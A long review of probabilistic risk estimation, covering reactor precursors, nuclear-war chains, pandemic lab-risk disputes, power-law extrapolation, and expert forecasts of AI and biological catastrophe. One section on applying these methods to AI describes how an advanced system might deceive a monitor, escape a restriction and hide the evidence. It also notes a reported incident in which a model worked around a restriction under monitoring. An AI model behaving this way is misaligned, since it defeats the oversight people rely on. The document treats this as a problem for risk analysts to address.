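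Minarick and Kukielka (1982) published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They began with about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. They estimated the rate of severe core damage at between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, which is 34 to 90 times WASH-1400's figure for a core melt, a somewhat narrower category. Yet many of the rates they found for individual failures were within a factor of ten of WASH-1400's. Errors of that size in two or three steps of an accident sequence are enough to produce the difference.

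Three events dominated the estimate: Three Mile Island, the loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and the cable-room fire at Browns Ferry. William Cottrell, director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory centre that carried out the study, wrote in the preface that Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the total. He thought the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or a hundred. The low end of that range agrees with WASH-1400, and Cottrell thought it quite likely that the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant.

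Such a total may also be too high because it counts the same risk twice, once in the accident and again in the near misses. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 precursors, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a melt, and one of them does. The expected number of melts is one, but an analyst who counts the melt as 1 and each of the other 999 events as 1/1,000 gets almost exactly two. This double counting can explain a factor of two, but not a factor of 34.

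Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, gives the estimated rate of severe core damage as 1 in 435 per reactor-year for 1969–79 and 1 in 6,250 for 1980–81. He attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and weaker links between failures. But *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the Oak Ridge National Laboratory report of the later estimate, could not show that all of the decreases in the underlying failure rates were statistically significant. The second period also lasted only two years and included no core melt.

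The programme has kept changing its selection rules and models, and Sattison warns against reading a long-term trend into its reports. In 1990 its analysts scored 28 precursors but set aside another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked information. Minarick told the NRC that a second look at a random tenth of the reports suggested his team's first screening had found about 83% of the precursors.

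The programme depends on a law requiring plants to report failures of safety functions, and on NRC inspectors permanently stationed at each plant. Sattison describes compliance as virtually absolute. Without such a system, an analyst who sees more precursors can't easily tell whether plants are becoming more dangerous or reporting more of their failures.

### Chains that lead to nuclear war

Researchers have divided the path to nuclear war into steps, much as accident models do for reactor accidents. *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), by the engineer Martin Hellman, calculates the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear war that grows out of a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It multiplies four estimates. A dangerous incident begins in about 6% of years, and about a third of such incidents become a major crisis. A crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading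 to the use of a nuclear weapon, which has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. The resulting probability of such a war is between 0.02% and 0.5% per year.

The first two numbers come from small counts of historical episodes. The last two, which account for the whole 25-fold width of the range, are not based on any cases, since no crisis of this kind has led to the use of a nuclear weapon. Beard and colleagues add that Hellman openly selected his evidence to avoid appearing alarmist. His range is therefore better read as a cautious argument that one path to war is dangerous than as an estimate of the total risk.

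Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled a different path, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their missiles in response. They used a fault tree and public information about warning systems and past near misses. The US National Academies reviewed such approaches in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) but did not offer a probability of their own.

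Shared causes also matter for false alarms. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once a year, and leaders would launch in response to one in a million such alarms in calm times but one in 100 during a crisis. If crises take up 2% of the time, the annual risk is about 1 in 5,000, and 99.5% of it comes from alarms during a crisis. An analyst who knew only how leaders had handled alarms in calm years would miss nearly all the danger. The risk would be higher still if tension also made false alarms more common by putting more forces on alert.

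Beard and colleagues recommend *Bayesian networks* for problems like this. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event can depend on several others, so a single "crisis" node can be linked to both the alarms and the leaders' response. This flexibility requires the analyst to supply a probability for each combination of conditions, often with little evidence.

### What a close call shows

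The risk of nuclear war is the frequency of dangerous situations multiplied by the probability that one ends in disaster. A nuclear close call raises the estimate of the frequency and lowers the estimate of the probability. Close calls can therefore support both the common reading that the world has been lucky and the reading that the safeguards work, since none of them led to war.

For asteroids, geometry determines the second quantity. Beard and colleagues describe asteroids of a certain size that have a 0.4% chance of striking the Earth each year. A century of records would probably contain no impact but might contain many near passes. If astronomers count every asteroid that comes within ten Earth radii, they are watching a target with 100 times the Earth's area, so about one in 100 of those asteroids should hit (ignoring gravity). Forty passes in a century would imply an impact rate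 of 0.4% per year, and more passes would always imply a higher rate.

Nobody knows the corresponding fraction for nuclear crises. Suppose historians find some number of close calls in 80 years, none of which led to war. The table gives the annual risk of war as estimated by three people with different priors about the chance that a single close call escalates.

| Prior for the chance that a close call leads to war | 1 close call | 10 close calls | 30 close calls |
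|---|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Fairly sure that it is about 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Either 50% or 0.1%, with equal odds | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

The second person holds their belief about as firmly as if it rested on 100 earlier cases, and becomes much more worried as the historians find more incidents. The third becomes less worried at first. Ten close calls without a war would be very unlikely if each had a 50% chance of escalating, so this person concludes that the safeguards are robust. After that, each further close call slightly raises their estimate of the risk.

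The table's figures hold only if the close calls were alike and independent, which is doubtful. Knowing why each one ended safely would help more. If a false alarm ended because a second warning system contradicted the first, that safeguard will probably work again. If it ended because one officer decided to ignore his instructions, another officer might follow them. Precursor analysts make this distinction when they ask which barriers were still intact. A count of close calls omits this information, so the prior determines the answer.

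### Applying the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of the method for general-purpose AI systems. An assessor works through a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. The assessor also works backwards from the harms, as in a fault tree. Because there is so little failure data, the assessor places likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and must write down the assumptions behind each choice.

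Giving each probability as a range is more honest than giving a precise figure, but multiplying ranges produces a very wide result. If a path to disaster has three steps and each probability is known only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000. The extremes are less likely than the middle if the errors are independent, but they become much more likely if the assessor has been too optimistic at every step.

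Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use six steps to produce a number:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into measurable quantities, such as the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of how much AI helps, such as scores on tests of hacking ability.
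5. Ask experts how those scores would change each quantity.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The method has been tested mainly on cyberattacks, where data on attacks without AI exist. It is also intended to cover loss of control of AI systems, which has no comparable baseline.

The independence problem also arises in estimates of AI risk. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so that 3% of attacks succeed. Experts think a new AI model is equally likely to leave a step at 50% or raise it to 90%, for an average of 70%. If the model's effects on the five steps are independent, the expected success rate is 0.7^5, or 17%. But a model that is good at one step will probably be good at the others. If all five rise together or not at all, the expected rate is 31%, so assuming independence would understate it by almost half.

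Most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, and the assumption is rarely justified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Correcting this is laborious, because five inputs have 10 pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45. In an earlier paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), several of the same researchers proposed using Bayesian networks to represent the links between inputs, with phishing as a case study. Analysts still have to estimate those links.

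### What reactors have that AI lacks

Engineers can test a reactor's parts separately. Pumps, valves and diesel generators exist in large numbers, and records of their failures supply the probabilities in the trees. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model doesn't divide into separately testable components. For example, researchers can't isolate the part that makes a model follow instructions and test it alone, so they have no failure rate for it.

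Reactor engineers also largely agree on the main ways a core can melt. The first precursor analysts needed only four standard initiating events for most of their work. AI has no such list. Jackson and colleagues note that cyberattack analysts at least share a catalogue of attackers' techniques, but nothing equivalent exists for loss of control. An estimate that adds up the scenarios someone thought of is therefore a lower bound on the risk, and nobody knows how far it falls below the true figure.

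The greatest difference from a nuclear plant is that an advanced AI system might look for ways around its safeguards. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. It might find a failure path that was not in the event tree. The safeguards might also not fail independently, because the same ability could let the system deceive a monitor, escape a restriction and hide the evidence. Multiplying their failure rates would then be wrong for the same reason as treating two cooling systems in one flooded building as independent.

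Precursor analysis faces the same obstacle. A developer may find an incident in which a model worked around a restriction, as Anthropic did during its monitored use of Mythos Preview. To score the incident, an analyst has to estimate the chance that it would have led to a catastrophe. One analyst might say 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10 million, and there is no agreed event tree showing which further steps a catastrophe would have required. The record of incidents is also incomplete. Jackson and colleagues say that near misses are poorly documented and that developers have reasons to keep them quiet. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that report problems, and a neutral body to collect the reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

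Proponents of risk modelling reply that the first reactor models also lacked data and borrowed some from other industries, but became more useful as reports accumulated. Murray and colleagues argue that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it forces people to state how a capability would lead to harm and shows which tests would reduce the uncertainty most. Proponents also argue that numerical forecasts can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the damage doesn't change, its makers have to explain why.

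Jackson and colleagues concede that nobody can check a catastrophe model against real catastrophes without waiting for the events it is meant to help prevent. They propose checking parts of the model instead. For example, trials could measure how much an AI model helps a novice hacker, and researchers could compare the results with the catastrophe model's estimates. They also favour building several models on different assumptions. If two models give different estimates of the total damage but both show that the same one of three safeguards would reduce it most, a developer can act on that result. But models can also produce the same result because they share an error or omission. Workshop participants raised a similar concern about using language models in place of scarce human experts, because the estimates would then come from the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

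These answers are stronger when the purpose is to find weak points than when a developer or regulator wants to show that the risk is below some threshold. Showing that requires an upper bound, which a sum over known scenarios can't supply. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues similarly advised the NRC to use event and fault trees much more widely to decide what to inspect and research, but generally to avoid using them to calculate absolute probabilities for systems without adequate data.

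## Biosecurity practice: estimating pandemics that have not happened

Biosecurity researchers have also estimated the chance of an unprecedented disaster by multiplying the chances of smaller events. The best-documented example concerns experiments that made bird flu viruses spread more easily between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. No virus from these experiments is known to have caused a pandemic. A defender and two critics of the work used the same two-step model to estimate the chance that one would, and their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million.

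### One model, two answers

The experiments set off an intense public debate. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to pause them for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. The US government stopped new funding for such work from October 2014 to December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

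In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the funding pause and gave an illustrative estimate of the risk, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then spreads worldwide. High-containment laboratories in the US had reported 4 infections over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. Simple epidemic models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infection would spread out of control. The resulting risk of a pandemic was 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year.

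They also estimated the death toll, assuming that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the paper reports 2 million to 1.4 billion. They put the expected toll at 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per year of work in one laboratory.

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, objected that historical averages ignored the precautions at laboratories like his at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands. None of the reported infections had involved a virus, so he started from a rate below one infection in 70,000 person-years. He lowered this rate further to allow for sealed cabinets, training, vaccination and antiviral drugs. He also lowered the chance of spread to allow for treatment, quarantine and the viruses' adaptation to ferrets. He concluded that,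 in a laboratory with ten staff, an infection would spread to other people less than once every 33 billion years.

Beard and colleagues cite this pair of estimates as evidence that a method can be clear without being objective. The gap between the two estimates can be divided into eight differences.

| Difference between the calculations | Factor by which it lowers Fouchier's estimate |
|---|---|
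| He counts fewer than one infection instead of four | 4 |
| His laboratory has ten staff, against an average of about 34 people with access | 3.4 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment and training | 10 |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of infections | 2.9 |
| Prompt antiviral drugs prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers release less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine keeps infected workers away from other people | 100 |
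| Viruses adapted to ferrets spread less well among people | 2 |
| All eight together | about 40 million |

### Which inputs cause the gap

Three round numbers, the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, together contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of the equipment and training, and assumed it was at least tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called this figure arbitrary. They also estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs together make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. The other factor of 100, for quarantine, is based on an adult ordinarily meeting about 100 people in five days and a quarantined worker meeting one or none.

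Quarantine and prompt treatment work only if someone notices the exposure, so they can fail together. Multiplying their effects treats them as independent. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed and spreads as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed. However well quarantine and treatment work on the other nine, they can't reduce the average chance of spread more than tenfold. Replacing Fouchier's combined factor of 10,000 with 10 would change his result from once every 33 billion years to once every 33 million years.

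An accident can also bypass the laboratory's precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which dangerous material left a containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed it was harmless. The laboratory's sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff do not protect people in the building that receives the material. If this route added even a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic per year, the total risk would be about 33,000 times Fouchier's figure.

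Fouchier was right that an average for ordinary laboratories probably overstates the risk at a better-protected one, and his critics agreed that assessors should make some allowance for this. But they noted that the 0.2% rate already reflects vaccination and treatment for many of the agents, so deducting their full benefit counts it twice. The evidence supports a lower estimate for his laboratory, but nowhere near 40 million times lower.

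### What data could narrow it

The absence of viral infections from the US reports is weak evidence. By the rule of three, zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15% per year, barely below the 0.2% in dispute. If only half of those laboratories worked with viruses, the limit rises to 0.29%.

Fouchier added that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Suppose ten laboratories did this work for ten years. The chance of no recorded infections would be 82% at a rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year and almost 100% at Fouchier's rate. The likelihood ratio is 0.82, so the lack of recorded infections is only weak evidence for Fouchier's rate over the higher one.

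Better records would help more. The US reports did not give separate laboratory-years for high-containment facilities, and they counted everyone with permission to enter, including people who rarely went in. Lipsitch and Inglesby preferred a record of hours worked at one US government institute, which had 3 infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That is more than 160 times the rate per person implied by the national reports. Regular blood tests of staff could reveal unnoticed infections and so help show how often quarantine would come too late, but many high-containment laboratories do not routinely do them.

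Whether viruses that spread among ferrets would also spread among people accounts for only a factor of two in the gap. Researchers can study this by comparing results in the two species, as Buhnerkempe and Gostic did with 240 ferret and human studies. The answer matters more for estimating the benefits of the research. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the strains made in ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their original estimate, but health officials who used the experiments to identify dangerous natural strains would be wrong at least three times out of four. If defenders of the work dismiss the ferret results when estimating the danger, they can't rely on them when claiming the benefits.

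A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was much closer to the critics' estimates. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) reports that Gryphon put the annual chance of a pandemic from an accident in US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1%. Divided among the 18 projects that the funding pause might have covered, this is between 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 18,000 per project. The lower probability is about 37,000 times Fouchier's estimate, and the higher is a little over half of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest.

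Someone who is 99% sure that Fouchier is right, and gives his critics the other 1%, should still put the risk at one in a million or more per laboratory per year. Almost all of that estimate comes from the 1% chance that the critics are right. Their lowest estimate would add no more than Fouchier's own figure only if the person gave them less than one chance in 3 million of being right.

### Extending a curve from smaller events

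Some researchers estimate the risk of a disaster by extrapolating from smaller events instead of modelling the steps that lead to it. They often assume that death tolls follow a *power law*, in which the share of events that kill more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). On a graph with logarithmic axes, this share forms a straight line with slope −α.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 71,000. They assumed one attack per year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly would cause human extinction. The annual risk of extinction from such attacks is then about 1.4 in a million.

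| Exponent α | Attacks that kill over 1,000 | Attacks that kill over 1 million | Attacks that kill over 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 71,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 63 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 660,000 |

Changing the exponent by 0.1 doubles or halves the share of attacks above 1,000 deaths, but it changes the share above 5 billion by a factor of more than nine. An exponent α fitted to n events has a standard error of about α/√n, so an estimate of 0.5 from 25 events could easily be wrong by 0.1.

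For wars, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power-law exponent of 0.41 from a record of 97 conflicts. With a record of that size, sampling error alone could move the estimated share of wars with more than 5 billion deaths about sixfold in either direction. The assumed minimum size of a war matters even more. Their formula sets it at one death, but if the record includes only wars with at least 1,000 deaths, the same exponent makes the share 17 times higher.

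A single line also probably does not fit both small and extreme attacks. An attack that killed billions would almost certainly have to spread from person to person, and a record of attacks that did not spread tells us little about how likely such an attack is. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their results initial guesses and compare them with a survey and a calculation based on the Gryphon report. The three approaches give annual extinction risks from about 1.6 in 100 million to 2 in 10,000, so the highest estimate is more than 12,000 times the lowest.

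The range of estimates matters for only some decisions. Even at the lowest estimate, they find that preventing extinction is at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work, because they count the lives of all future generations. When they discount future lives, whether preventing extinction is more cost-effective than ordinary healthcare depends on which estimate they use.

### What pandemic records support

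Natural epidemics provide a longer record. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. They fitted a curve to the 25 or so that killed more than about 200,000 and found a tail parameter of 1.62, which corresponds to an exponent α of about 0.62. A power law with an exponent below 1 has no finite average, because a single new event can be larger than all the earlier ones combined.

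An epidemic can't kill more people than the world's population, so Cirillo and Taleb capped death tolls at 7.7 billion in their calculation. They estimated that epidemics above the threshold kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Their estimate is higher because it allows for epidemics larger than any so far.

Their tail parameter has a standard error of 0.52, and this uncertainty greatly affects estimates of the most extreme epidemics. Under their fitted curve, about 1.1% of epidemics above the threshold would kill more than a billion people. Lowering the parameter by one standard error, with nothing else changed, reduces that share to 0.2%, and raising it by one standard error increases the share to 2.9%.

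The shape of the curve is also uncertain. *Scientific comment on “Tail risk of contagious diseases”* (Corral, 2020) showed that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits the same 72 epidemics about as well as Cirillo and Taleb's power law. Unlike their power law, it has a finite average. Both of Corral's fitted curves imply that about a third of epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths kill over a million people. The share that kill over a billion is 2.9% under the power law and 0.4% under the log-normal. No epidemic in the record killed a billion people, so the data are almost no help in choosing between these two figures.

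Corral also found that the exponent rises as analysts exclude more of the smaller epidemics, so it has no stable value to extrapolate. This undermines the claim that pandemic deaths follow a power law, but not Cirillo and Taleb's warning that past averages can understate the danger, because a log-normal distribution as wide as Corral's also produces rare, enormous epidemics.

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) studied four centuries of epidemics, measuring the length of each outbreak and its deaths relative to world population. It estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now happens about once every 400 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 332 to 489 years. This estimate may be less precise than it looks, because Marani and colleagues reported in an earlier conference abstract that the annual probability had varied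 between 0.27% and 1.75% since 1600.

The interval therefore does not cover changes in the underlying rate. Marani and colleagues think environmental change could as much as triple the annual probability of extreme epidemics in the coming decades. Tripling it would raise the chance of an epidemic like that of 1918 within a century from 22% to 53%. Records of past epidemics are useful for natural disease, but they contain very little information about viruses that people might make or release deliberately.

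### Adversaries who adapt

Terrorists, unlike natural viruses, can respond to the defences they face. The US Department of Homeland Security used event trees to assess the risk of bioterrorism, as nuclear engineers do for reactor accidents. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council criticised this approach because fixed probabilities suit mechanical failures better than the choices of an opponent. The committee recommended models that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe the defences and pursue their own goals.

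Suppose attackers choose one method 90% of the time, with a 10% chance of success, and another method 10% of the time, with an 8% chance, so 9.8% of attacks succeed. A new defence then cuts the first method's chance of success to 1%. If attackers keep choosing each method as often as before, the overall success rate falls to 1.7%, but if they all switch to the second method, it falls only to 8%. Using a model that assumes no switching, we would estimate that the defence prevents 83% of successful attacks, when it prevents only 18% if all the attackers switch.

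Real attackers may not know about a defence or may lack the skill to switch, so the result could lie anywhere between these figures. Analysts who assume a perfectly informed attacker can overstate the risk. Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that experts have long debated whether terrorism should be assessed quantitatively at all. Suggested improvements include simpler models, a discussion of the threat in words, and estimates from a representative range of experts.

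### Forecasts of AI-enabled risk

Righetti uses a six-part model to estimate how AI could change the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. In this model, the annual probability would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) if AI systems passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. Six subject experts and five *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, reviewed the model and gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%.

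The overlap between the two ranges doesn't mean the increase is in doubt, because several inputs are the same in both scenarios and errors in them largely cancel when Righetti compares the two. One shared input, the chance that the authorities stop an attacker, could change if attackers or police adapted to the new technology.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They asked for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that probability. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

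The median expert in the survey gave an estimate of 1.25% for a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The survey also asked about safeguards, and the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts therefore expected these measures to remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, explains that the measures also included keeping the weights of frontier models closed, so the 0.4% would not apply if developers released such models for anyone to download.

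Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Their 1.5% risk estimate for this case may still be unreliable. A forecaster whose overall estimate is 0.3%, and who would give 1.5% if AI passed the test, can't think there is more than a 20% chance of that happening in time. Someone so wrong about the timing may also have misjudged how much passing the test would change the risk.

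A later survey suggests that forecasters did not simply adopt the higher figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, although the definition now also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

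These forecasters also predicted the result of an experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the others could also use AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the three core tasks, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%.

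When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the 2028 risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable, because only nine people in the trial had completed the core tasks. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which may be a poor guide to the help available in 2028.

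The forecasters' answers also became more alike in the second survey, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the new evidence. They said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the 2028 risk would rise to 0.7%.

Waiting until the end of 2028 probably won't show whose estimate was right. The chance of a year without a large human-caused outbreak is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%.

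## Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are harder to check than forecasts of an epidemic in 2028, because the outcome will not be known for decades. Anyone relying on them needs another way to decide whose judgement to trust. The usual way is to check how accurate the same people were on questions that have since been resolved.

### How researchers elicit and score judgement

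The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09. The *logarithmic score* depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. A long record also shows whether a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

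The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that turns such records into weights. Experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, a calibrated expert's ranges should miss the true value about twice, and would miss it ten or more times only about once in 140,000 attempts. Cooke's method gives practically no weight to someone who does that badly. Among reasonably calibrated experts, it gives more weight to those with narrower ranges. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

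Testing experts on questions with known answers is sensible when those questions resemble the real one, as they might for engineers estimating how often a new valve will stick. Nobody has such questions about AI extinction. Twenty questions are also too few to test estimates of very small probabilities. If an expert gives each of 20 events a one-in-a-million chance and the true chance is one in a thousand, there is still a 98% chance that none of them happens.

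Ordinary scores have the same weakness. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. The first gets a penalty of 0.01 on that question and the second gets almost none. If the first also gave the winner of an election 70% and the second gave 60%, the election would favor the first by seven times that difference.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million questions to be 95% sure of the first forecaster getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

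Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the noise comes from luck on ordinary events. If both answer the same questions, their scores on ordinary events cancel out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their conclusion still holds, however, because there aren't 1,000 independent questions about rare events that resemble AI extinction closely enough for skill to carry over.

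A further problem with extinction questions is that nobody will be alive to score them if the answer is yes, so a forecaster who cared only about the score would answer zero whatever they believed. Some researchers avoid this with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. They hope that thinking hard will move everyone towards the truth, so that the truth becomes the best guess at what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that when there is little evidence, the best guess may be the last published median.

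### The tournament of 2022

The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters. They worked in four stages: first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's arguments. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar says participants could win prizes for persuasive written reasons, and reciprocal scoring applied to questions about years after 2030.

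| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| The same: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Forecasts varied widely around each group's median. The middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Few forecasters changed their minds after months of argument, even though they could earn money for persuading others.

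People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. High scores may not be a good reason to trust the lower estimates, however. Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into AI.

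The two groups also disagreed less about what to do than the table suggests. When the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median extinction risk of 0.225%, which rose to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. AGI meant roughly AI that could cheaply replace human labour. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% under the same assumption. This narrows the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, and the rest must come from different views of what such systems would do and how people would respond.

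### How the short-run forecasts fared

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this result and those on three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

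Each of the four results alone favours the experts over the superforecasters by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they are far from independent because all four depended on how quickly language models improved. The combined evidence is probably closer to the ratio for a single result than to 65 to 1. It also concerns the pace of AI, which is only one part of the risk.

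The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The typical individual in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change, although taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. The correlations between accuracy on the short-run questions and forecasts of the long-run risks were all close to zero, so we can't use the scores to decide whether to believe 0.38% or 3%.

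The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel the institute has since set up to answer questions repeatedly over three years. In early answers, experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute had to revise its first report after critics noticed a problem with one question, which asked panellists to predict how the panel itself would later judge AI progress. A panellist who is certain that 30% of the panel will call progress rapid should answer 30%, but that doesn't mean they see a 30% chance of rapid progress.

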